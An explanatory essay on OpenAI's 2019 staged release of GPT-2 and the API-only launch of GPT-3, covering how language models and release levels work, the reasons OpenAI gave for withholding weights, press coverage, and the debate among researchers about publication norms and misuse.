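# OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and API-only launch of GPT-3, 2019–2020

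## What is a language model, and what does it mean to release one?

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse, then published it in stages that ended that November. In June 2020 it offered its successor, GPT-3, only as a paid online service, and it has never published the model itself. To understand either decision, a reader needs to know what a developer has after training a model and which parts of that other people can obtain.

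### How a language model works

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each word that could follow. An example in the Wolfram Institute's *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* starts from the words "The best thing about AI is its ability to". The program returns a ranked list of candidates, in which a word like "learn" would stand near the top and a word like "Tuesday" near the bottom. It picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and runs the same calculation on the longer text. A few hundred rounds of this make an essay. (The units are often fragments of words, known as tokens, but the principle is the same.)

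Predicting text well requires a good deal besides grammar. In June 2018, OpenAI described a small test of the first model in the series, now known as GPT-1. The researchers added the word "very" to the end of sentences from film reviews and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. The more probable word was correct about 80% of the time, although nobody had trained the model to judge reviews.

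The model calculates these probabilities through a long series of arithmetic operations. Its parameters are the numbers in those operations that training adjusts, and they start at random values. The developer runs a large body of text, the training data, through the model. At each position, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a few thousand books, about 5 gigabytes of text. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. The full GPT-2 has 1.5 billion, more than ten times as many as GPT-1, and GPT-3 has 175 billion.

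Training produces a file of parameters. People call this file the weights, although weights are strictly only one kind of parameter. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model without the developer's permission.

A developer can publish or withhold a model's weights, its training data, the training code that adjusts the weights, and the much shorter sampling code that loads the finished weights and produces text. There is usually also a paper describing the method. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts these items by whether they allow outsiders to use the model, analyse its risks, or build another like it. The distinction matters because developers can release some items without the others. A team with enough skill and computing power can use a published paper to build a comparable model, which researchers call replication, even if the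 original weights are withheld. Developers also often release the weights without the training code and data. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that outsiders can then use and alter the model but cannot reproduce it from scratch. It therefore calls such models open-weight and reserves "open source" for releases that include the code and data as well.

Most of the argument about release has been about weights, largely because of cost. Training GPT-1 took a month on eight graphics processors. Fine-tuning a finished model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of texts to give it a particular style or skill, takes far less. In 2019, OpenAI gave the example of fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that it could write reviews for a given star rating and product category. A person who downloads the weights gets the expensive part of the work for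 free and can then adapt the model to their own purposes, including ones the developer would have refused to serve.

### Levels of access

A developer has several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a government-commissioned review of the science, distinguishes seven levels of release. The table below follows these levels and adds what control the developer keeps at each.

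| Level | What a user can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read whatever the developer chooses to publish about the model | Everything: no outsider can reach the model | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted use | Type requests into an app or website | Record and filter use, change the model, shut out a user | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Send requests from their own software and build products on the answers | The same, and cap how many requests each customer sends | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
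| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model with their own examples, without receiving the weights | The same, and decide what kinds of fine-tuning to offer | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable weights | Run, study, alter and copy the model on their own machines | Set licence terms and publish newer versions, but not monitor private use or recall copies | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code under a restrictive licence | Also examine and rerun the training | Try to enforce the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
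| Fully open | All of this, for any purpose | Publish newer versions and hope that people adopt them | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

In this setting, an API, or application programming interface, is a service that accepts a customer's text and sends back the model's output, while the weights stay on the provider's machines. Researchers can learn more about a model this way than through a website, because a program can send thousands of systematic queries. Solaiman notes that EleutherAI, a collective of volunteer researchers, used such queries to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models on offer. The provider can monitor use, enforce its rules, slow down or cut off a customer, and correct a fault in the model for everybody at once. Offering a model through an interface that allows this control is usually called structured access, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces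 to the researcher Toby Shevlane.

That control is incomplete, because customers share passwords and some attacks on a model require only the ability to send it queries. Bengio and colleagues also describe distillation, in which someone trains a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs and reproduces part of its ability without access to the weights. API access also has a drawback for customers, who depend on the provider to keep their data private and the model version unchanged. People who run a model on their own hardware can ensure both themselves, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Release*.

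The largest change in the table comes when the weights become downloadable, because the developer can then no longer reverse a decision it regrets. Websites that host models, such as Hugging Face, can take a file down, which will stop casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it and pass it on. Users can also fine-tune away the safeguards the developer trained into the model. Licence terms still apply, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that they restrain users much. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids military use, yet Chinese military researchers allegedly used them. The developer's loss of control also has benefits, since it lets universities study a model's inner workings and lets speakers of a small language adapt it without waiting for a company to take an interest.

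Being allowed to download a model is also different from being able to use it. Solaiman and colleagues give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters. Its weights take up 405 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter and twice that at two bytes, and even the smaller version needs at least eight processors that cost about $25,000 each. At two bytes per parameter, the full GPT-2 takes up about 3 gigabytes and GPT-3 about 350. A good home computer could hold GPT-2, but GPT-3 would have needed a set of data-centre processors, so quite different groups of people would have been able to use the two models if their weights were released.

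Staged release means publishing a family of models from smallest to largest over time, with a review between the steps. It seems better to think of it as a way of moving between levels of access than as a level of its own, which is how Solaiman classifies it. The full GPT-2, for example, started out closed to the public in February 2019 and was downloadable by November. Staged release only works if the weights stay secret until the developer is ready to publish them, but they may leak before then. In 2022 the company Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, and the weights leaked after 12 days.

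### Publication habits before 2019

Machine learning had unusually open publication norms, the shared expectations about which results, code and weights researchers make public and when. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) described the leading developers as practising a "high but not maximal" degree of openness. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their newest work at conferences and posted it online, as academics did. They sometimes released code with the papers. Companies closer to selling a product tended to be more secretive.

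Altruism was only part of the reason. Able researchers wanted to publish to build their reputations, so a company that forbade it would have had trouble hiring them. A company could also give software away and earn money from something that the software made more valuable. Bostrom thought the near-term effects of openness were mostly good, but he worried that in the longer run, free sharing of code and methods might leave several rivals so close together that none could slow down for safety without falling behind. His concern was about very advanced AI and had little to do with misuse such as fake reviews or spam, which OpenAI would cite in 2019.

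In 2018, OpenAI published GPT-1 along with its weights, explaining that the month of training "only has to be done once" and that others could now avoid it. That November, Google released BERT, a model that beat earlier systems on 11 language tasks. *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) announced the release of the source code, the code for the initial training and a set of trained models. Devlin and Chang said that anyone could now fine-tune a first-rate question-answering system in about 30 minutes on one of Google's specialised cloud processors, or in a few hours on a single graphics processor. Devlin later named the open release, with its clear code and thorough instructions, as one reason for BERT's success.

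These precedents are weaker than they look. Google trained BERT to fill in words missing from the middle of a sentence, which makes it much better suited to classifying text and answering questions than to writing long passages. OpenAI presented GPT-1 mainly as a base for fine-tuning on similar tasks. Before GPT-2, developers had little experience sharing the weights of a model whose main appeal, and main danger, was fluent writing.

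### What OpenAI had said about openness

Critics of both GPT decisions would hold OpenAI to its early statements. In its December 2015 founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit, as it remained until it added a profit-making arm in 2019. It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and that it would share any patents with the world. This was a strong statement of intent, reinforced by the company's name, but it committed OpenAI to less than many later readers have assumed. OpenAI did not promise to publish everything, and its list of what researchers might publish did not include trained models.

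In an early version of its mission page, OpenAI promised that it would "not keep information private for private benefit", but said it expected in the long term to create formal processes for keeping technologies private "when there are safety concerns". An outsider who sees only that a model has been withheld cannot easily tell whether the reason is safety or private benefit, especially when it is both.

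OpenAI shared a lot in these years. Clark (2018), then its strategy and communications director, told a US House committee in April 2018 that the company's contributions so far included new algorithms, along with their code, and tools that other researchers used.

That same spring OpenAI published its Charter, which set out the principles it meant to follow in pursuing artificial general intelligence. It defined this as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research at the time, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It expected the same concerns to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important.

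The sentence is a forecast rather than a rule. OpenAI did not say how capable a model would have to be for the company to withhold it, who would decide, or whether "publishing" meant papers, code or weights. The company still released GPT-1 with its weights after the Charter came out. The first major application came the following February, when OpenAI quoted the sentence to explain why it would not publish the full GPT-2.

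## What did OpenAI withhold in February 2019, and why?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in a blog post on 14 February 2019 and released the technical paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019), the same day. The paper's main finding was that a program could pick up skills such as translating and answering questions just by learning to predict the next word, and that larger versions picked up more. The improvement with size was a major reason for the company's worry about misuse.

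### What GPT-2 could do

Most earlier language models were trained on a single kind of text, such as news articles or novels. Radford and colleagues wanted as much variety as possible, but the large public copies of the web contained too many unintelligible pages. They instead gathered pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to. They kept only links with at least three "karma", the site's points for approval, which they took as a sign that somebody had found the page interesting, educational or funny. This gave them 45 million links, which came to just over 8 million documents after they removed links from 2018 onwards, duplicates, and Wikipedia pages, because many tests draw on Wikipedia.

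Variety mattered because ordinary web pages contain tasks along with their answers. For instance, a writer may quote a French sentence and then give the English, and a model that learns to predict such pages well will also learn some translation. The researchers therefore tested GPT-2 "zero-shot", meaning without further training for each test.

GPT-2 set records on seven of the eight language-modelling datasets they tried. One of these, LAMBADA, consists of passages whose last word a person can guess only with at least 50 tokens of context. GPT-2 got the word right 63% of the time, against a previous best of 59% and a human score above 95%. (It needed some help: without a filter that ruled out very common words, the figure was 53%.) Researchers also score such tests by perplexity, which measures how improbable the model made the correct words:

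perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of words, and p is the probability the model gave to each correct word, given the words before it. A model that always gave equal probability to each of 100 words would have a perplexity of 100. On LAMBADA the previous best was 99.8, and GPT-2 scored 8.6. GPT-2 missed the record on only one of the eight datasets, the One Billion Word Benchmark, where it scored 42 against a record of 22. The benchmark's compilers had shuffled its sentences, which removed the long-range structure that GPT-2 was good at using.

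OpenAI also reported that GPT-2 scored 71% on Winograd schemas, up from a previous best of 64%. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", and the program has to work out what "they" refers to. Later work cast doubt on whether the score showed understanding. According to *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (Mitchell, 2019), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI noticed that some of the sentences contained giveaways, since words like "lions" and "predators" often appear together. When they tested GPT-2 on schemas without such clues, it scored 51%, about what guessing would give.

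The trend across sizes was probably more important for what OpenAI did next. Radford and colleagues had trained four models, and accuracy on LAMBADA rose with each increase in size, from 46% for the smallest to 63% for the largest. The largest still underfitted its training text, so there was room for a bigger model to do better. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, later wrote in *Import AI 375* (2024) that he and his colleagues saw in GPT-2 "all the successors to it that could be built by simply scaling it up".

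Most people encountered GPT-2 through samples of its writing rather than its benchmark scores. *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI* (Kahn, 2019) reproduces one sample, in which OpenAI supplied two sentences about the theft of a train carriage of nuclear material in Cincinnati and the model continued with a news report. The report reads smoothly and includes a location on the downtown line, a federal investigation and a statement from the energy secretary, but it also contains mistakes that a quick search would reveal. It names the secretary as Tom Hicks, when Rick Perry held the post, and places Research Triangle Park at the University of Cincinnati instead of in North Carolina.

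OpenAI was fairly candid about GPT-2's limits. It disclosed that it had chosen the samples by hand and that a good one took a few tries. GPT-2 produced something reasonable about half the time on subjects that came up often in its training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but could do badly on technical or obscure ones. It repeated itself, changed topic abruptly and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. MIT Technology Review tested the model for *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) and found that it was often remarkably realistic, but that much of its output was gibberish with a coherent surface.

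Mitchell had a similar experience later that year with a half-size version, which she prompted with the false statement that vaccines cause autism. After several runs she got a fluent and alarming passage with links to two real scientific papers on unrelated subjects. The passage later included the statement that vaccines "may not cause autism".

### What OpenAI published and what it kept

Radford and colleagues used the name GPT-2 only for the largest of their four models. OpenAI released the smallest and withheld the other three. OpenAI originally gave the sizes as 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters. It later admitted that it had miscounted, so the models now usually appear as 124M, 355M, 774M and 1.5B.

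| Item | In February 2019 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Technical paper | Published | |
| Sampling code | Published | |
| Weights of the 124M model | Published | |
| Weights of the 355M, 774M and 1.5B models | Withheld | Published in stages by November 2019 |
| Training code | Withheld | |
| Training text | Withheld | A portion published in May 2019 |

The training text has never come out in full. Hugging Face, which hosts the models, still describes it as unreleased.

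MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) puts the model OpenAI released in February at 8% of the size of the full one. The released model was about as large as GPT-1, and the 355M model that OpenAI held back was about as large as the biggest version of BERT. GPT-1 and BERT were both already public. In size alone, then, the February release offered the public nothing new, although its training text was larger and more varied than GPT-1's. Radford and colleagues disclosed more in the GPT-2 paper, which describes the model's design, its four sizes and their method of collecting text.

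In February, OpenAI committed only to discussing its strategy publicly again in six months, not to publishing what it had withheld. It added the term "staged release" to the post in a May update, so in February journalists and researchers were discussing a model that OpenAI had withheld indefinitely.

### The argument for withholding

OpenAI observed that language models were becoming easier to steer towards coherent, customised text in large quantities. People could use these models to build writing assistants and better dialogue agents, and perhaps to improve translation and speech recognition. But people could also use them to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or fake posts on social media, and automate spam and phishing (deceptive messages meant to extract passwords or money).

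All four of these abuses already existed. OpenAI noted that malicious actors, some of them political, were using fake accounts and dedicated teams to harass people online. It argued that text generators, together with tools for faking images, audio and video, were making fake content and disinformation campaigns cheaper. It said the public would need to become more sceptical of text, just as deepfakes already required more scepticism about images.

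How much money GPT-2 could save a spam or disinformation campaign depends on which part of the campaign is expensive. Someone still had to write the prompt, read the results and discard the half or more that came out badly. A spammer can tolerate many bad results, but someone planting a news story has to be more selective. OpenAI did not estimate the saving. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, told MIT Technology Review that people could easily create fake news without AI. That is true, but it doesn't establish whether they could do so as cheaply.

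The list of abuses was also largely conjecture. Clark told the magazine that the team had "quickly discovered" how easy it was to generate malicious-seeming text, but OpenAI introduced the four uses with "We can also imagine". In 2024, Clark conceded that the company had not done enough experiments to justify each use, and had done none for impersonation. He thought they had gone wrong by asking what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the technology, when few organisations had comparable skill and resources.

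OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish the result. It thought that withholding the weights would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It did not propose to restrict the research itself, because the methods were so central to AI that controlling them would slow down the whole field. This seems to explain why it published the paper but not the weights, which would have spared others the cost of training.

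The company called its approach "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the maker first and publishes after the maker has had time to fix it. The comparison is loose, because no single company could fix the public's susceptibility to fake text. OpenAI called for better technical and non-technical countermeasures, and it urged governments to monitor the effects of AI and track its capabilities more systematically. In 2024, Clark still endorsed that recommendation to governments.

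OpenAI wrote of its decision that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", but it believed that AI researchers would eventually have to settle on publication norms for potentially harmful work, as their colleagues in biotechnology and cybersecurity had long been trying to do. It suggested that GPT-2 might represent the "early beginnings" of the safety concerns forecast in its Charter. The decision was evidently meant partly as practice. That August, Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if none existed, someone had to generate them.

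This is arguably a better reason for withholding GPT-2 than the four abuses, because it could hold even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. But it also made the announcement harder to interpret, because readers could not easily tell how much of the decision was based on GPT-2 itself and how much on future models.

### "Too dangerous to release"

In its post, OpenAI attributed the decision to "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and, further down, to concerns about "large language models being used to generate deceptive, biased ...". OpenAI did not call GPT-2 itself dangerous in either passage, and the phrase most people remember, "too dangerous to release", does not appear in the post.

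The phrase spread through press coverage that OpenAI had prepared for. According to The Next Web, the company emailed information to selected journalists under an embargo, a common agreement not to publish before a set time. Alec Radford, the paper's first author, explained to VentureBeat how the model made its predictions. The embargo ended on 14 February, and several stories appeared that day.

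Wired headlined Tom Simonite's article "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". In a post carried by Zeus News, the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton singled out that headline and complained that nearly every news site had produced its own version of the story within days by paraphrasing the outlets that had it first. The headlines of these versions differ on who judged the model too dangerous. Nieman Lab's *A new AI fake-news generator may be "too dangerous to release"*, from 15 February 2019, puts the judgement in quotation marks and qualifies it with "may be". TechRadar's *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release* doesn't identify who made the judgement, while The Hustle's *OpenAI says its new robo-writer is too dangerous for public release* attributes it to the company.

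Other reporters were more exact. Kahn wrote that OpenAI had withheld the most powerful versions because of their potential for misuse in disinformation. Clark had told MIT Technology Review that people could use the technology for propaganda if it matured, which he thought might take "one or two years".

OpenAI later said that it had been unsure whether GPT-2 was safe and was more concerned about text generators in general, and that it had not meant journalists to think it knew the model was dangerous. The Next Web still put much of the blame on the company. OpenAI's email had been half about the new model and half about the ethics of publishing models at all, and journalists understandably read the second half as a comment on the first.

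The headlines simplified OpenAI's position more than they misrepresented it. OpenAI did decline to release the full model because of what people might do with it, which in everyday speech is close to calling it too dangerous to release. But the headlines left out OpenAI's uncertainty, its release of a small version, and its plan to revisit the question within months. These omissions mattered because if the full model came out and little happened, a firm verdict of danger would look foolish, while a precaution taken under uncertainty could still look reasonable.

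People still repeat the stronger version. In April 2026, surprisetalk (2026) shared a February 2019 Slate article on the forum Hacker News under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*, and a commenter asked for a compilation of such "classic OpenAI moments". That June, people on social media attributed the phrase "too dangerous to release" to Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI in 2019 and now runs its rival Anthropic. Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper and was one of seven people who signed the post, so he shares responsibility for the decision. But the post does not contain the phrase, so his signature is not evidence that he used it. The attribution is unsupported unless an interview or message from 2019 shows that he did.

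## What did critics and defenders say about withholding GPT-2?

Many AI researchers objected to OpenAI's decision, and much of their first response was mockery. Vincent (2019), in *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing*, reported a running joke in which researchers announced a breakthrough of their own and regretted that it was too dangerous to share. Longer arguments soon followed on blogs, in a panel discussion and in The Gradient, an online AI magazine that published an essay on each side. Some critics thought GPT-2 was close to harmless, while others thought text generators were a real threat and wanted the model released so that people could build defences. The defenders mostly accepted that GPT-2 used familiar methods and that somebody would copy it before long.

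### The charge of a publicity stunt

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the announcement an irresponsible publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society*. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and director of machine learning research at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait.

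Zachary Lipton argued the point at more length in "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues", a post on his blog Approximately Correct. He considered the results "interesting but not surprising" and thought they did not merit a press campaign that included an animation of dancing text. He wrote that OpenAI had done this before, when it got New York Times coverage for showing that a program trained towards the wrong goal will behave in ways its makers dislike. He also blamed the news business, where he said overworked journalists have to meet readers' demand for a steady supply of AI stories and the blogs of famous laboratories are just reliable enough to use. Even so, he found it plausible that the fake articles had genuinely worried OpenAI's staff.

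One of Lipton's readers, who ran a health communication centre at Northwestern University, replied that work specialists find routine can still astonish people who follow the field from a distance. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that every layperson he had spoken to was amazed. He thought academics were judging the work by its technical novelty, while the public cared about its effects on society.

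OpenAI planned to lead with the danger. In an interview on the day of the announcement for 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, its policy director, Jack Clark, compared the company to a lawnmower manufacturer that opens its press campaign by admitting that the mower leaks oil. He said journalists felt that such problems got too little coverage, and he hoped that giving them an example would lead to a better discussion.

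OpenAI sought the publicity deliberately, but the worry behind it may still have been sincere. Lowe (2019), in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, noted that a non-profit can expect more donations when its research makes the news, and he conceded that outsiders could not know OpenAI's main motive. He trusted the company because he had interned there and knew many of the people involved, so this is little reassurance to readers who did not know them.

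Toby Shevlane's interviews for his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, provide somewhat better evidence. A senior member of OpenAI, whom he calls Cameron, remembered people asking the company not to release the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018. A month or two later, Cameron generated fake news about Brexit on a laptop in an airport and alarmed colleagues by posting the samples. Cameron also expected the public reaction to be awful. Cameron was recalling these events afterward, but the account describes people who were both worried and wanted attention, which seems more likely than either motive alone.

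Some complaints about OpenAI's handling of the press are valid regardless of its motives. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model while refusing academics, so independent experts could not tell the public how advanced the model was. EFF also noted that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment. Miles Brundage, an OpenAI policy researcher, told Vincent that the company had warned journalists that the model sometimes broke. He said it had hoped they would notice and report this themselves, but they did so less than it had expected.

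OpenAI could have avoided the fuss by saying nothing. According to Lowe, one researcher thought that the AI laboratory DeepMind had acted more responsibly when it announced WaveNet, a generator of realistic speech, without mentioning ethics. Lowe answered that some companies review research before releasing it, but that nobody outside knows what standards they apply. Amanda Askell, another OpenAI researcher, similarly told 80,000 Hours that speaking openly at least let people who disagreed with the decision see how the company had reached it.

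### Whether GPT-2 was different enough to withhold

Lipton thought withholding the model made sense only if OpenAI's technology differed from everyone else's, and he saw no such difference. He expected that any of dozens of comparable groups could have produced similar work within a month or two. He had trained a network in 2015 to write product reviews in the style of a particular reviewer, so he considered the risk several years old. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI had said it expected others to copy the model and only wanted to buy time. Lipton replied that trying to address an objection is different from answering it convincingly. He did not explain why a short delay would have no value.

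Another researcher, whose tweet Shevlane quotes, joked that GPT-2's perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was 0.8 lower than the previous best, "So it's dangerous now." The figure is right, since GPT-2 scored about 17.5 and the previous best was 18.3. But GPT-2 improved far more on LAMBADA, which tests long context. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, relied on that result in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), because a program needs long context to write a long coherent passage.

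Lowe argued from his experience in late 2016, when he searched the output of his own dialogue systems for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context. He doubted that a colleague would have believed a machine wrote OpenAI's best-known sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes.

Lipton and Lowe could both be right, since a familiar method can give new results at a larger scale. Shevlane calls the difficulty this creates for developers the "identification problem". To justify a delay, a developer has to point to an ability that is both risky and not yet widely available. AI research mostly advances in small steps spread over many papers, so each step looks too minor to withhold. A developer that calls its model dangerously new is also claiming credit for an advance, and university researchers already felt that companies took too much credit. This probably explains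 some of the anger about hype.

Delip Rao, an expert in text generation who had worked on detecting fake news, thought OpenAI had not spent enough time showing that the model was dangerous. He told Vincent that writing quality rarely limits fake news, because much of it consists of passages copied from other stories. Spam filters check signals such as the sender's IP address and recent activity, so fluent prose alone will not get past them. Brundage replied that OpenAI had consulted outside experts, but admitted that it should have distinguished more precisely between GPT-2's abilities and the risks of text generators in general.

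Zelikman accepted that GPT-2's longer articles were inconsistent, but he worried more about astroturfing, or faking popular support. His example was the fake comments backing the US communications regulator's decision to drop net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. People could recognise those comments because they followed nearly the same template, and hiring people to write varied ones is slow and expensive. GPT-2 could write any number of short, varied comments supporting any position.

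Rao's point about copied news stories does not apply to astroturfing, because a model has little room to contradict itself in a two-sentence comment. His point about spam filters does apply, because an astroturfer still needs accounts that look genuine. Generating the text is only part of the work of such a campaign, and neither Rao nor Zelikman measured how large that part was.

### The harm to other researchers

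Anandkumar agreed that automated spam and misinformation were a real threat. But she told Vincent that restricting this one model would not help, because a government running online propaganda could afford to rebuild it, while most academics could not. At a panel discussion that VentureBeat reported on, she added that the policy would most harm students and researchers in marginalised communities, who had the fewest resources.

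EFF was more concerned about precedent. Google had released BERT less than six months earlier, and other researchers had already built a great deal on it. Companies have commercial reasons to keep data and code private, and the expectation that everyone publishes is one of the few pressures on them to share. If a respected lab broke with that expectation, others might too. Sebastian Ruder's newsletter *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order* (2019) raised the same concern and added that researchers could not assess a model's potential for misuse without access to it.

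Mitchell noted that OpenAI had presented GPT-2 as research, and that academic publishing norms require enough detail for others to replicate the work. Without the weights and data, nobody could verify the published scores. Lowe, however, thought OpenAI had met the field's usual standard. It had posted hundreds of unselected samples and disclosed how many tries each showcased sample took, which he had seldom seen in other papers. He still wanted to know how many different prompts it had tried.

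Brundage told Vincent that OpenAI was "acutely aware" of the trade-off and might invite more outsiders to test the model. He and Askell also mentioned a possible partnership programme for vetted researchers. By October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, was treating OpenAI's approach as a possible model for others. It argued that sharing with trusted partners reduced the advantage that secrecy gives to large institutions. That seems right, though OpenAI still chose who could check its work.

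Two of the critics' arguments are in tension. If dozens of laboratories could match GPT-2 within a month or two, academics might not have to wait long for a public copy either. Withholding the model would then have done little good but also little harm, and the main concern would be the precedent.

### Would public awareness protect people?

In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor at the magazine, divided technologies that people can misuse into destructive and deceptive ones. Destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, do physical harm. Knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, so society has to restrict the materials and the instructions. Deceptive technologies, such as deepfakes, work by changing what people believe. Zhang thought they lose most of their power once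 the public knows what they can do, so the best defence is to publicise them as widely as possible.

Zhang's main example was photo editing. Stalin had historical photographs altered to remove rivals he had executed, at a time when few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later made such editing easy enough for high school students, and Zhang thought society had suffered relatively little harm "precisely because everyone knows about Photoshop". He expected people to learn the same scepticism towards generated text.

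Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to deceive many people. The unicorn story gives the animals one horn in one sentence and four in the next, and a prompt about talking unicorns makes nonsense harder to notice. He softened this argument after Alec Radford, the GPT-2 paper's first author, pointed out that Zhang had linked to the wrong page of samples. The correct samples were much closer in quality to those OpenAI had selected.

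He accepted a short delay between publishing the paper and releasing the code for a particularly dangerous deceptive technology, so that a quick-moving attacker could not exploit the public's surprise. If OpenAI believed GPT-2 was such a case, he wrote, it should commit to a release date.

EFF also objected that OpenAI had set no publication date. OpenAI had borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where the process always ends in publication, but had no plan to publish. EFF thought waiting would only increase the risk, since powerful institutions would be rebuilding the model while the public learned little about it. Zelikman would have supported a delay of some months if he had believed that lawmakers and researchers would deal with the problem in any set period. He did not, so he preferred that OpenAI simply refuse to release the model.

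Zelikman also rejected the comparison with Photoshop. People use pictures mostly to reinforce what they say in words, he argued, and words carry nearly all of what we tell each other about the world. He considered three ways in which people might adapt to a flood of realistic fake comments:

- Websites could verify every user, but this would threaten anonymity, and Twitter had verified only about 0.1% of its accounts.
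- People could listen only to those they already trust, which would create echo chambers and make open forums useless.
- People could write at greater length to show that they are human, but few want to write an essay every time they comment, and better models would catch up.

I think his objection can go further, because photographs and comments persuade people in different ways.

 

A photograph is persuasive because people treat it as a record of an event, and it loses that status once they know how easily someone can alter it. Text never had that status, since everyone already knows that people lie in writing. A reader who sees a thousand comments against a policy takes the number as a sign of what other people think, without taking any one comment as proof. Lowe argued that disinformation campaigns work for this reason.

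A reader who knows that some of the thousand comments are fake still cannot tell which ones. Discounting them all protects the reader from manipulation but also means ignoring the people who wrote sincerely. That outcome would satisfy someone who only wants to derail a public discussion. Awareness therefore probably protects people fairly well from a fake news article, whose source they can check, but much less well from a large number of fake comments.

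A company can raise public awareness of a text generator by running a public demonstration, without publishing the weights. Zhang, by contrast, credited open source for a website displaying computer-generated faces, which he pointed out had reached far more people than research blogs do.

### Howard's undecided case for release

Howard set out the case for releasing GPT-2 because he thought it had received little careful attention, though he said he did not claim to know the answer. He began with the cost of reproducing the model. Extrapolating from GPT-1, he assumed that GPT-2 would need 80 graphics processors for a month. Renting them would cost around $50,000, and trial and error might double that.

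On these figures, withholding the weights would give everyone at least a couple of months to prepare and keep the model from anyone without about $100,000 to spend. Howard welcomed the time. He did not want AI researchers to accept the equivalent of zero-day attacks in computer security, which exploit a flaw before defenders have had a chance to fix it.

The price barrier troubled him because it kept out the public but not the most likely abuser. He thought that would be a foreign power expanding an existing disinformation campaign, which could easily pay. He believed the only practical defence was to use the same tools to identify and push back against the fake text, and he expected a large community to be better at this than a few organisations, as it had been at building Wikipedia. He thought releasing the model would bring misuse sooner, but withholding it would leave people with fewer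 defences and less understanding. His conclusion on whether OpenAI should release it was "Frankly, I don't know."

Much of this depends on whether defenders need the weights. The weights can help researchers build detectors, which Rowan Zellers later gave as a reason for releasing Grover, his own fake news generator. But if Rao was right that spam filters rely heavily on account behaviour, part of the defence does not need the weights. OpenAI could also have given them to defenders without publishing them. EFF asked for full access for academics, and Zelikman suggested sharing the model with some non-profit institutions under contract. Either plan would have eased Howard's dilemma, though it would have left out the many volunteers he was counting on.

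### Practising before the danger is clear

Some defenders' arguments did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. Lowe was unsure whether the model warranted so much caution, but he expected researchers to eventually build something seriously open to misuse and thought they should decide how to handle it before then. Researchers had exposed biases in systems used for loans and court sentencing only years after those systems came into use. Lowe proposed a workshop at a major conference and a safety checklist for authors to complete before releasing their work. Zelikman likewise wanted the field to practise on "lower-consequence examples".

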